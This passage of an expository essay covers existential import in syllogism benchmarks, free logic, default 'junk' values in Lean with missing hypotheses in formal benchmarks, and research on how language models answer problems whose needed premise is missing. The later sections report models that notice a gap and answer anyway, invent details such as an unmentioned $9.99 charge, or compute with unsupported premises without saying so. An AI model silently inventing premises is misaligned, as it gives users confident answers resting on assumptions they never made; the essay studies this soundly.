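4. Ua (from 3, calling one of the unicorns a)
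5. Ha (from 1 and 4)
6. Ga (from 2 and 4)
7. ∃x(Gx ∧ Hx) (from 5 and 6)

Without line 3, the proof stops at "if a is a unicorn, then a is hairy and has magic powers". The background convention that the domain contains at least one thing doesn't help, because that thing may not be a unicorn. Adding the premise that would repair Barbari, that something has magic powers, wouldn't help either, because that thing might not be hairy.

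### Benchmarks that assume the terms have members

The SemEval-2026 Task 11 competition asked teams to build systems that judge the validity of syllogisms regardless of their content. The correct answers assumed existential import. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report that the organisers confirmed this. Their system translates each syllogism into logical formulas for Prover9, a theorem prover that doesn't make this assumption, so they had to add the existence premises themselves. Another entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), counts 24 valid forms, the total under existential import.

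Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, inferred the convention from the data. They found seven items whose validity depends on it, all of which they classed as Felapton, and the organisers had labelled all seven valid. Their system takes a vote among five language-model classifiers and consults the logic solver Z3 when the vote splits three to two. For every "all" or "no" premise, they gave Z3 an extra formula stating that the premise's subject has members.

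That rule repairs eight of the nine forms. It fails for Calemop, where S is not the subject of either premise. One of the errors that Akinfaderin and Diallo print is a Calemop, although they label it Felapton. Its premises are that any rose is a flower and no flower is a tree, and it concludes that some trees are not roses. The extra formulas state that there are roses and flowers, but the conclusion follows only if there are also trees. Z3 therefore judged the argument invalid, while the official label is valid.

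Akinfaderin and Diallo blame the language model that extracted the argument's structure, which they think may have swapped subject and predicate or missed the negative. But Z3 would have returned the same verdict from a perfect extraction, because their system, which was meant to supply missing premises explicitly, left one out. Swapping the terms would have fixed the problem, because "no tree is a flower" would have led the system to add the premise that there are trees.

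Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, states explicitly that every term in his benchmark has members and notes that this assumption affects some labels. His 256 forms include 24 valid arguments and 24 sets of three sentences that can't all be true. Nine in each group would have different labels if terms could be empty. Chen used newer models than the January study did, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, but he was testing whether added context could change their correct answers. His results therefore don't show which reading of "all" these models adopt when nobody specifies one.

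### What 33 models accepted

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *A Syllogistic Probe*. They had language models generate 200 sets of three concepts. In half of the sets, the subject term S has members, and in the other half, S is a coherent idea with no real instances. A panel of other models had to agree unanimously on whether S had members. The researchers then put each set into all 24 forms, in English and Chinese, which gave 9,600 syllogisms.

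Each model received two scores. The traditional score is the percentage of syllogisms it accepted as valid, since all 24 forms are valid if the terms have members. The modern score is the percentage it judged correctly on Boole's reading, which makes 15 forms valid and the other nine invalid. A model that follows Boole perfectly gets 100% on the modern score and 15/24, or 62.5%, on the traditional one. A model that accepts every syllogism gets 62.5% on the modern score and 100% on the traditional one.

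Neither score can distinguish a model that follows traditional logic from one that calls every argument valid, because the test contains no arguments that both traditions reject. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 100% and 62.5% on the English syllogisms in the main results, which is what either kind of model would score.

The two scores also overlap heavily. For any model that accepts all 15 uncontroversial forms, they add up to 162.5%, so one determines the other. The table gives the percentage of English arguments in the nine disputed forms that each model rejected, which is easier to interpret. Zang and colleagues tested the open models with both a plain prompt and one that first asks whether the model thinks the three terms are empty sets and tells it to keep that in mind. They don't say which prompt the closed models received.

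| Model | Prompt | S has members | S is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not stated | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Not stated | 97% | 4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Not stated | 80% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Plain | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Asks first | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Plain | 20% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Asks first | 29% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 3% | 0.4% |
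| Llama 3.3 70B | Asks first | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Plain | 2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Asks first | 9% | 11% |

GPT-5 always followed Boole's modern logic, in which "all" does not imply "some", in both Chinese and English. Llama and Gemma accepted nearly every inference. Zang and colleagues conclude that models move from traditional to modern logic as they get larger, and that training them to think before answering speeds up this shift. However, only the Qwen family clearly makes the switch.

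The effect of thinking is less consistent than that suggests. The main results for the open models come from the prompt that asks about empty sets. With the plain prompt, thinking raised the rejection rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 20% to 66% on terms with members, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also improved. But thinking lowered the rate from 65% to 40% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 93% to 80% for Qwen3-NEXT-80B-A3B. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the spread between them is now more informative than any single score.

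### Convention or silent assumption?

A model that accepts Darapti may have assumed, without saying so, that there are unicorns, or it may have followed the traditional convention, which the SemEval organisers would have marked as correct. The answer "valid" doesn't show which of these happened.

Zang and colleagues' consistency scores give a little evidence about whether a model follows a convention. They count how many of the 24 forms received the same verdict from a model across all 100 sets of concepts. A model following a convention should be consistent on every form, since validity depends only on an argument's form. With the plain English prompt, Qwen3-8B with thinking was consistent on 15 forms. It also accepted every argument in the 15 uncontroversial forms, so its verdicts must have been mixed on all nine disputed forms. It apparently had no settled convention about existence, and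 its answer depended on the concepts involved or on chance.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's results are harder to explain. It rejected 97% of the disputed arguments when S had members and 4% when S was empty. The rate dropped similarly in Chinese, from 71% to 3%. A fixed convention wouldn't produce that gap. A habit of assuming from general knowledge that S has members wouldn't either, because it should make a model more willing to accept arguments about things that exist.

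Most of the other models also did somewhat worse with empty terms. Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct when there are no instances to think about. That seems doubtful, because an empty S provides a counterexample to all nine forms by making the conclusion false while both premises can still be true. Perhaps the models treated an invented class as having members in an imagined situation, as people do with a puzzle about imaginary animals. The study doesn't test this. Gemini's gap is far larger than the others', and a quirk of the prompt or the run could also be responsible for it.

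The prompt about empty sets seems to make the hidden assumption explicit. With this prompt, Qwen3-8B with thinking rejected 94% of the disputed arguments about terms with members, up from 66%. Zang and colleagues interpret this as better compliance with modern logic. But a model that follows the prompt and decides that the terms are not empty has the premise the disputed forms need. It could then reasonably accept them, although the modern score would count that as a mistake. Qwen3-8B rejected more of them instead, which suggests that the prompt cued it to apply Boole's rules.

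A better test would compare three versions of the prompt, one stating that every class mentioned has members, one stating that some may be empty, and one leaving this unspecified. The test would also allow the answer "valid if there are unicorns", which a choice between "valid" and "invalid" rules out. If a model rejected Darapti when the prompt stated that classes may be empty but accepted it when this was unspecified, it would be assuming by default that the classes have members. Researchers could then check whether its reasoning chain stated that assumption. Zang and colleagues scored only the final verdicts, a limitation they acknowledge.

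Even GPT-5's perfect score may not carry over to ordinary prose. Logic textbooks cover these nine forms, and a model can learn to reject them by name. Suppose a school's rules say that all students who fail the June exam must resit it in August, and that everyone who resits pays a fee. A model drafting the school's budget writes that some of the students who failed will pay the fee in August. This inference has the form Barbari, and its conclusion is false if everyone passed. But it sounds like a plain application of the rules, and nothing in the request would prompt the model to treat it as a syllogism.

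## What must a proof add when a term may refer to nothing?

Darapti needs a premise stating that there are unicorns. An argument about a named individual can need a similar premise, stating that the name refers to something. Classical logic, the system most textbooks teach, makes this premise unnecessary by requiring every name to have a referent. Free logic lifts that requirement, so a proof has to state or derive the existence of the things it names. Many formal proof languages, which let a computer check mathematics line by line, instead give every expression a value, even "1 divided by 0". A condition that mathematicians take for granted can then be left out of a theorem without causing an error.

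### What classical logic takes for granted

Classical logic assumes that the domain contains at least one thing and that every name refers to something in the domain. Logicians call a logic inclusive if it drops the first assumption and free if it drops the second.

The second assumption lets us prove that Pegasus exists:

1. Pegasus = Pegasus (a logical truth)
2. ∃x(x = Pegasus) (from 1)

Line 2 is the usual translation of "Pegasus exists". It follows by existential generalization, the rule that whatever is true of a named thing is true of something. The companion rule, universal instantiation, lets us infer "t is A" from "everything is A" for any name t. In *Free Logic* (2024), Frost-Arnold uses it to derive "Atlantis exists" from "everything exists", an inference that is valid in classical logic.

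Logicians can keep "Pegasus" and "Atlantis" out of their formal languages, but people often reason with a name before they know whether it refers to anything. To explain why Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory, the astronomer Le Verrier postulated a planet between Mercury and the Sun and named it Vulcan. There is no such planet, but anyone who treated "Vulcan" as a name in classical logic couldn't have considered that possibility, because "Vulcan does not exist" is a contradiction in that logic.

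### The rules of free logic

Karel Lambert coined the term "free logic" in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010), he presented it as continuing modern logic's revision of Aristotle's logic. Modern logic allows a class with no members, and free logic also allows a name with no referent.

Free logic uses E!t to mean "t exists". "All" and "some" still range only over things that exist, and the two classical rules each gain a premise:

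- From "all x are A" and E!t, infer A(t).
- From A(t) and E!t, infer "some x is A".

Here A(t) means that t is A. The proof about Pegasus now fails, because going from line 1 to line 2 requires the premise that Pegasus exists.

A general premise can't replace E!t, the premise that t exists. Suppose I argue that I think, that whatever thinks exists, and that I therefore exist. "Whatever" covers only things that exist, so the second premise is trivially true, and I can't apply it to myself without first assuming that I exist.

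### "Pegasus flies"

The systems of free logic share these rules but differ in how they treat atomic sentences, which apply a basic predicate to one or more names without words like "not", "if" or "all". Positive free logic allows some atomic sentences about Pegasus to be true. Negative free logic makes them all false, and neutral free logic gives them no truth value. "Pegasus exists" is usually false in all three, so it is an exception to the neutral rule.

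| Sentence | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pegasus flies" | True or false, by stipulation | False | Neither |
| "Pegasus does not fly" | The opposite | True | Neither |
| "Pegasus is Pegasus" | True | False | Neither |
| "Pegasus exists" | False | False | False |

A positive system usually has two domains, an inner one for things that exist and an outer one that also includes things that don't. "Pegasus" refers to something in the outer domain, while "all" and "some" range over the inner one. Critics find the outer domain extravagant.

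The other two systems resemble the two sides of the dispute over the king of France. In 1974, Tyler Burge developed a negative free logic for phrases like "the king of France." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as essentially Russell's, except that it treats the phrase as a genuine name-like term. On this theory, "The king of France is bald" is false. On the neutral view, as on Strawson's, it is neither true nor false. One drawback of the neutral view is that if "Pegasus flies" has no truth value, then on the simplest neutral rules neither does "Pegasus doesn't both fly and not fly," although it looks like a law of logic.

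### One argument in each system

The following argument uses invented words so that nobody can use background knowledge. Every wumpus is a tumpus, and Alex is a wumpus. So Alex is a tumpus, and therefore something is a tumpus. "Alex is a wumpus" is an entity-introduction premise, which is a premise that brings an individual into the argument. In the table, W stands for "is a wumpus", T for "is a tumpus" and a for Alex.

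| Line | Classical | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ∀x(Wx → Tx) | Premise | Premise | Premise | Premise |
| 2. Wa | Premise | Premise | Premise | Premise |
| 3. E!a | Not needed | Extra premise | From 2 | From 2, on one standard |
| 4. Wa → Ta | From 1 | From 1 and 3 | From 1 and 3 | From 1 and 3 |
| 5. Ta | From 2 and 4 | From 2 and 4 | From 2 and 4 | From 2 and 4 |
| 6. ∃xTx | From 5 | From 3 and 5 | From 3 and 5 | From 3 and 5 |

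To see why positive free logic needs the extra premise, suppose Alex is a fictional character, a wumpus but not a tumpus, and there are no real wumpuses. Line 1 is true because nothing that exists is a counterexample, and line 2 is also true, but line 5 is false. Adding "every wumpus exists" wouldn't help, for the same reason that "whatever thinks exists" didn't.

In negative free logic, an atomic sentence can be true only if everything it names exists. The premise that Alex is a wumpus therefore implies that Alex exists, and line 3 is a derived step. Frost-Arnold quotes Lambert's view that this is "perhaps the most important difference" between the negative and positive systems.

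In neutral free logic, whether the proof needs E!a as a premise depends on what we require of a valid argument. If true premises only have to lead to a true conclusion, line 3 follows from line 2, because "Alex is a wumpus" can't be true unless Alex exists. The step fails if we also require that a false conclusion have at least one false premise. If Alex doesn't exist, "Alex exists" is false but "Alex is a wumpus" has no truth value, so E!a has to be a premise. The atomic premise establishes Alex's existence on both standards only in negative free logic.

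In negative free logic, "Alex is a wumpus" implies that Alex exists, but "Alex isn't a wumpus" doesn't. An argument from a negated premise may therefore need E!a ("Alex exists") as an extra premise. For example, "everything that isn't a wumpus is a tumpus" and "Alex isn't a wumpus" don't together imply "Alex is a tumpus", because if there is no Alex, the second premise is true and the conclusion is false. Which premises imply existence can also depend on an arbitrary choice of basic terms. If we take "adult" as basic and define "minor" as "not an adult", then "Alex is an adult" implies that Alex exists and "Alex is a minor" doesn't. If we take "minor" as basic instead, the reverse holds.

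*On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (Antunes and Rodrigues, 2024) avoids this asymmetry in a logic for databases that may be incomplete or contradictory. In this logic, an atomic sentence and its negation each imply that the name refers to something the database recognises, since otherwise neither sentence would convey any information. This is closer to how presuppositions behave in conversation, where a sentence keeps its presuppositions when it is negated.

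Under positive free logic, then, a language model that goes from "Alex is a wumpus" to "Alex is a tumpus" has left out a premise, though under classical logic it hasn't. Negative free logic seems the most sensible choice for puzzles like this, because a user who writes "Alex is a wumpus" presumably means to introduce Alex. It also gives a clear account of Dana's return ticket. "Her return ticket is valid until seven" implies that she has a ticket, but here the model wrote the sentence, which was neither one of the user's premises nor derived from anything.

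### Giving every term a value

Some mathematical terms refer to nothing, such as "1/0" and the limit of a sequence that doesn't converge. Positive free logic makes "1/0 = 1/0" true, but we still need a convention for whether 1/0 is greater than 1/0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that settling on a convention can take a lot of effort for no benefit.

Frege's solution was to let every empty term refer to one arbitrarily chosen existing object. Lean takes a similar approach. It is a widely used language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each proof establishes its statement. Every function in Lean is total, meaning that it returns a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves a value undefined, Lean's main library, Mathlib, assigns a default value, which users call a junk value. Dividing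 by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the square root of −1 in the real numbers. In the natural numbers, which are the whole numbers from 0 up, subtracting 3 from 2 also gives 0.

Setting 1/0 to 0 doesn't cause a contradiction. Multiplying both sides by 0 would give 1 = 0 only if (1/0) × 0 simplified to 1, and it doesn't, because the law (a/b) × b = a applies only when b isn't 0. Wayne notes in *divide by zero* that many theorem provers use this definition, but that what suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language.

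The main argument for default values is that they simplify proofs. If Lean required a proof that c ≠ 0 whenever someone wrote a/c, people would have to prove it even where it makes no difference. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c as the standard example. The equation still holds when c is 0, because both sides are 0. Sebastien Gouezel adds the change-of-variables formula for integrals. Nobody has to check that the integral exists, because if it doesn't, both sides take the same default value.

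One alternative is to require a proof that the divisor isn't zero, as Agda does, though it first tries to find the proof itself (Mulligan 2015, *Adventures in Formalization 4*). That proof does the same job as E!t. Another alternative is a division function that returns either a number or a marker meaning "no value". Kenny Lau shows how to write one in Lean in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), but asks people not to do it in Mathlib. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, finds the same drawbacks in free logic and in adding a special "undefined" value. He also rejects a third truth value, because mathematicians would have to give up classical logic for little benefit.

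### The extreme value theorem without its hypothesis

According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval [a, b] reaches a largest value. Authors often leave a ≤ b unstated because the notation presupposes it. In Lean, [a, b] is also valid when b is less than a, and it then stands for the empty set.

The theorem holds for any set K of real numbers that is closed, bounded and not empty. If f is continuous on K, there is a point c in K such that f(x) ≤ f(c) for every x in K. In the proof that follows, f(K) is the set of values that f takes on K.

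1. K is closed and bounded, and f is continuous on K (premises)
2. K has at least one member (premise)
3. f(K) is closed and bounded (from 1)
4. f(K) has at least one member (from 2)
5. f(K) has a least upper bound, M (from 3 and 4)
6. M belongs to f(K) (from 3 and 5)
7. There is a c in K with f(c) = M (from 6)

Without line 2, the proof fails at line 5. Every number is an upper bound of the empty set, so the set has no least upper bound. The theorem also becomes false, since the empty set is closed and bounded, every function is continuous on it, and it contains no point c. Lean accepts false statements, so an author who forgets line 2 will get no error message until somebody tries to prove the theorem.

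Default values can make the omission harder to notice. Suppose the author defines "the maximum of f" as the least upper bound of f(K), which Mathlib sets to 0 when K is empty. Consider two claims about it:

- Doubling f doubles its maximum.
- Adding 1 to f raises its maximum by 1.

Both claims presuppose that f has a maximum. If K is empty, the maximums are all 0, so the first claim is still true, because 0 is twice 0, but the second is false. Only the second claim needs the hypothesis that K has a member, and the wording doesn't show this difference. Buzzard and Gouezel's examples are like the first claim and are a good reason not to require the hypothesis everywhere. But people who write formal statements still have to check which kind of claim they have made.

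### How often conditions go missing

A Lean proof can be correct and still not prove what its author intended. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mismatches in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI theorem provers. Their programs flag suspicious expressions, such as a division where the program can't prove that the divisor isn't zero. Across 10,318 entries, the programs produced 4,833 findings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 subtractions of natural numbers that might go below zero. For 398 of the findings, the programs proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample.

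These totals overstate the problem, partly because the researchers checked 13 versions of the five collections and counted repeated problems separately. About half of the 398 proven defects also seem to be of one kind, in a single collection, ProverBench, where problem files declare facts as axioms instead of proving them. That is a serious fault in a test, but it isn't a missing condition. FormalMath, the largest collection, gives a better idea of the rate, with 141 proven defects in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%.

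The other findings are only warnings. The researchers labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that the condition the program was looking for was indeed missing in 42 cases. Even a missing condition doesn't prove that the statement is wrong, as (a + b)/c shows.

One of the FormalMath examples that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give is worse than they suggest. The original problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version leaves out "positive", and they note only that n can now be 0. But every natural number divides 0, so 0 has infinitely many divisors, and Mathlib's function for listing them returns an empty list by default. The sum is therefore 0, but the premise requires it to be 2⁰, which is 1. Since the premise implies that 0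 = 1, anything follows from it, and a prover can solve the problem without any number theory.

Here the missing condition made the problem trivial, whereas in the extreme value theorem it made the statement false, because the two conditions belong in different places. Removing "K has a member" extends the theorem to a case where it fails, while removing "positive" from the premise about the sums makes that premise stronger, and in this case contradictory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, which is true of a dropped conclusion but often not of a dropped hypothesis. Another of their examples is a problem about 997 points in a plane, where the task was to show that there are at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The Lean version didn't require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so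 the statement was false until someone corrected it.

A missing hypothesis may also be harmless. The researchers' main illustration is a textbook exercise about a linear map T from a vector space V, where the Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. The result is true without this condition, although the researchers call it essential. The exercise asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps onto its entire range. Any complement of the null space works, and every subspace has a complement, whatever the dimension of V. The Lean version is therefore a correct theorem that is more general than the exercise.

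Defects like these can raise or lower test scores. The researchers picked 20 problems with proven defects and gave them to two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B. Neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. But in ProofNet, another of the collections, many of the faulty statements were too easy, and the provers scored lower on a repaired version.

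### A lemma that leaves out infinite dimensions

A condition can also stay in a statement but change its meaning. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, describe a library of more than 22,000 lines of Lean that AI agents wrote from the mathematicians' own informal text. One lemma in that text concerns two subspaces, U and V, of a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. If U is finite-dimensional and has a smaller dimension than V, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in U.

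The first Lean version expressed "smaller dimension" with a Mathlib function that returns the dimension as a natural number. No natural number can represent an infinite dimension, so the function returns 0 in that case. If V is infinite-dimensional, the hypothesis then requires the dimension of U to be less than 0, which is impossible. The Lean lemma was true and correctly proved, but unlike the informal lemma, it did not cover infinite-dimensional V. The current version compares dimensions as cardinal numbers, which can be infinite.

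The library tests for empty theorems by requiring AI agents to prove that each statement's hypotheses hold in at least one case and fail in at least one other. The dimension lemma would have passed this test, because its hypothesis holds for many finite-dimensional spaces. Clason and colleagues also consider having agents match each formal hypothesis to a piece of the original text. That wouldn't have caught the error either, since the text does contain a condition on the dimensions. To catch it, a reviewer has to know what the function returns for an infinite-dimensional space.

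The test found a problem in the textbook theory itself. Methods that choose their settings from the noise level alone, a common kind, can satisfy a hypothesis of one convergence theorem only in trivial cases. Yet a standard textbook states that all the methods it considers satisfy this hypothesis. The theorem passed the test at first because an agent supplied a trivial case, in which the operator sends everything to zero. The researchers found the problem only after they ruled out such cases. The agents had already proved correctly that the methods converge, but without using the theorem, which the informal proofs they were given relied on. Their finished proofs therefore gave no sign that anything was wrong with the informal ones.

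Clason and colleagues now try to define each new function only where it has a meaningful value, and add hypotheses that rule out Mathlib's defaults. This makes the proofs longer, which used to be the main argument against doing so. They consider the extra length unimportant now that AI agents write the proofs.

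## What do models do when a needed premise is missing?

Dana's case left some doubt about which premise, if any, the model had relied on. Experimenters can remove part of that doubt by taking a problem with a known answer and deleting a condition the answer depends on. They then know what is missing, and a model that still gives a definite answer must have filled the gap somehow.

A model can answer a problem with a missing premise in three ways. It may not notice the gap. It may notice the gap, mention it in its reasoning chain, and answer anyway. Or the problem may resemble a familiar one, and the model may fill in the usual condition from memory, sometimes even though the user deliberately changed it. The final answer can look the same in each case, so the most useful studies also examine the chain or compare closely matched prompts.

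### Longer chains, fewer refusals

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, built 990 problems of this kind. In their definition, P stands for the original premises, P′ for the ones left after removing one, and F(P, Q) for the set of answers to question Q that P entails. A problem is missing a premise if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

Removing a premise never lets us derive more, so this means that the remaining premises entail no answer at all.

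The largest set consists of 582 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, each with one number removed. Another swaps questions between problems, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends with a question about how many pencils "she" has. The rest are formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), and 58 competition problems that lack a condition.

The seven reasoning models were OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B. Fan and colleagues compared them with five models that had no special training in reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. The table gives results on the GSM8K problems for nine of the twelve models. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A response counts as declining if it names the missing premise and either refuses to answer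 or asks for more information.

| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, premise missing | Declined when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 148 | 131 | 54% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 40% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1 outputs | 519 | 2,302 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |
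| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16% |

Most of the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, while the other models wrote about the same amount or less. Fan and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning training handle these problems better. This is true for most of the models tested, but o1, a reasoning model, declined to answer slightly more often than any model without reasoning training. On the competition problems, it declined 31% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o.

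The extra length usually came after the model had noticed the gap. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each step of the chains for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such a doubt in 95.5% of its responses to the GSM8K problems, on average at about the second step, yet it declined to answer only 17% of the time. In the rest of the chains, the models went back over the question, guessed at what the user meant and tried out assumptions.

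Some of the 95.5% may be habitual hedging. A chain of reasoning counted as doubtful if even one step expressed doubt, and long chains have many steps. The published rates also cover only problems with a missing premise, so we can't tell how often the same models express doubt about solvable problems.

The score for declining does not distinguish open accommodation of a missing premise from silent accommodation. A model that writes "assuming each sprint is 60 metres, he runs 540 metres a week" has stated its assumption, but it would count as failing to decline, just like a model that gives only the number. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) separates these responses with a five-way classification. The results from Fan and colleagues therefore show that models often answer anyway, but not how many of those answers left the assumption unstated.

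### How often do models notice?

Two studies distinguish between models that fail to notice missing information and models that notice it but answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a judge model to check whether each reasoning chain recognised that information was missing and whether the model declined to answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, did a similar check on 404 unanswerable questions. Their judge first read only the question and the chain, so the final answer couldn't influence its verdict on whether the model had noticed the missing information.

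The table divides the responses into three groups. The figures for Qwen3-4B are approximate, because Li and Gu report only that it identified the gap in "nearly four of five" cases.

| Model | Study | Noticed, did not answer | Noticed, answered anyway | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Gu and colleagues | 19% | 27% | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Gu and colleagues | 21% | 32% | 47% |
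| Qwen3-4B | Li and Gu | about 45% | about 34% | about 21% |

Models notice the missing premise but continue anyway in roughly a third of the responses in two rows, and in slightly less in the other. The share of responses that show no sign of noticing varies much more. The reason isn't obvious, because the two studies drew many of their questions from the same collections and defined noticing in similar ways. The difference could come from the models, the judges or the mix of questions.

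Li and Gu's main example is a payphone call that lasts 36 minutes and costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem doesn't give the rate for the first sixteen minutes. A model typically identifies this gap within a few sentences, then invents a rate and gives an exact price. It could instead have given the price as four dollars plus sixteen times the missing rate, which uses all the information in the problem without adding an assumption.

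Someone who reads such a model's whole chain can see that the rate was missing and that the model invented one, so the accommodation is silent only to someone who reads just the final price. Readers who have both the chain and the answer can therefore find some of the premises that the answer leaves unstated.

Telling models to check for missing information mostly helps them act on the gaps they notice. When Gu and colleagues did this, the DeepSeek model declined in 93% of the cases where it noticed a gap, up from 41%, but it noticed gaps in only 57% of cases, up from 45%. These uneven gains suggest that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate abilities.

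Telling models not to fill in missing information doesn't always work, though. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told five reasoning models not to add any assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models declined to answer between 17% and 54% of the unanswerable mathematics problems. Some responses never reached an answer within 10,000 tokens. Others gave a complete solution based on invented details. In one, the reasoning begins by listing what a television advertisement offers, including a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentions.

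That chain contains no sign that the model detected a gap. It presents the invented charge as if the question had given it, so a reader could find the error only by checking the question. However, the source problems come from well-known competitions, so the charge could be a detail partly recalled from the original problem.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted failed responses partway through and asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable. The explanations were often right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models already knew it was unanswerable. But the request presupposes that the question is unanswerable, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the gap after being told there is one.

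*RealFin* (2026) calls filling a gap with a default "implicit assumption completion". Its test removes a condition from multiple-choice finance questions and replaces the correct option with "None of the above". Models frequently chose a specific option anyway, but the choice alone doesn't show whether they had detected the missing condition.

### Signals inside the model

A model may have information about a missing premise even if its written reasoning never mentions the gap. Li and Gu trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-4B's activations, recorded before the model began to reason. The classifier separated solvable from unanswerable questions with an average score of 0.957, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

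A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so this result is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) gives stronger evidence. Using questions such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined, Du and Hu found a direction in the models' activations that separated possible from impossible questions. Pushing the activations along that direction changed how often models treated a question as invalid, but pushing them along random directions did not. The direction was almost unrelated to the one involved in refusing harmful requests, so Du and Hu describe the failure as one of "routing" rather than recognition.

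*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) offers a possible reason why models often answer despite such signals. In the models it covers, the components that promote answering act earlier than those that promote declining, and the later ones often fail to reverse the result. If this is right, some of the responses in the table above that showed no sign of noticing may come from models that noticed the missing premise and answered without mentioning it.

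### Newer comparisons

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap between reasoning models from six families and versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering solvable ones. Overall, the other versions were better at declining than at answering, although four of the six pairs accounted for most of this pattern. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

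Tsvilodub and colleagues found less support for the claim that a missing premise makes reasoning chains much longer. Chains for unanswerable questions were at least as long as the others, but the researchers estimated only an 85% probability that they were longer. Their prompt told the models that information might be missing and instructed them to stop as soon as they detected this, which may have reduced the effect.

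They also tested people and analysed answers from 83 of them. The participants identified unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models and spent about as long on them as on solvable ones. But their task was easier because they first saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to decline in free text.

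Much more capable models also mention problems without acting on them. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write code that predicts, for example, a child's risk of harm if a welfare agency doesn't investigate a report. Past investigations affected the recorded outcomes, so code that simply predicts those outcomes estimates the wrong thing. When the prompt didn't hint at this, five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, mentioned the issue without addressing it in their code in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses.

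Those requests are only a related case, because nobody had deleted a premise from them. Some of the responses also included an explicit statement that their predictions reflected past practice. A user who ran the code without reading the explanation would not know about this limitation.

### Premises that a model can compute with

A missing premise may be easier to overlook when the prompt supplies something in its place. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this by adding an unsupported premise, one that the problem itself doesn't state, to the question at the end of a GSM8K word problem.

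The experiment has a two-by-two design with 150 items per cell. The added premise is either usable, meaning that it supplies a number the model can compute with, or inert. It also concerns either a person in the problem or somebody who doesn't appear there. In one item, the problem gives no prices and the question asks for a total in dollars, after one of these two premises:

- Inert: Jones was born in Ohio.
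- Usable: Jones sells each item for $3.

With the inert premise, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that the total couldn't be determined. With the usable premise, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price appeared only in the question.

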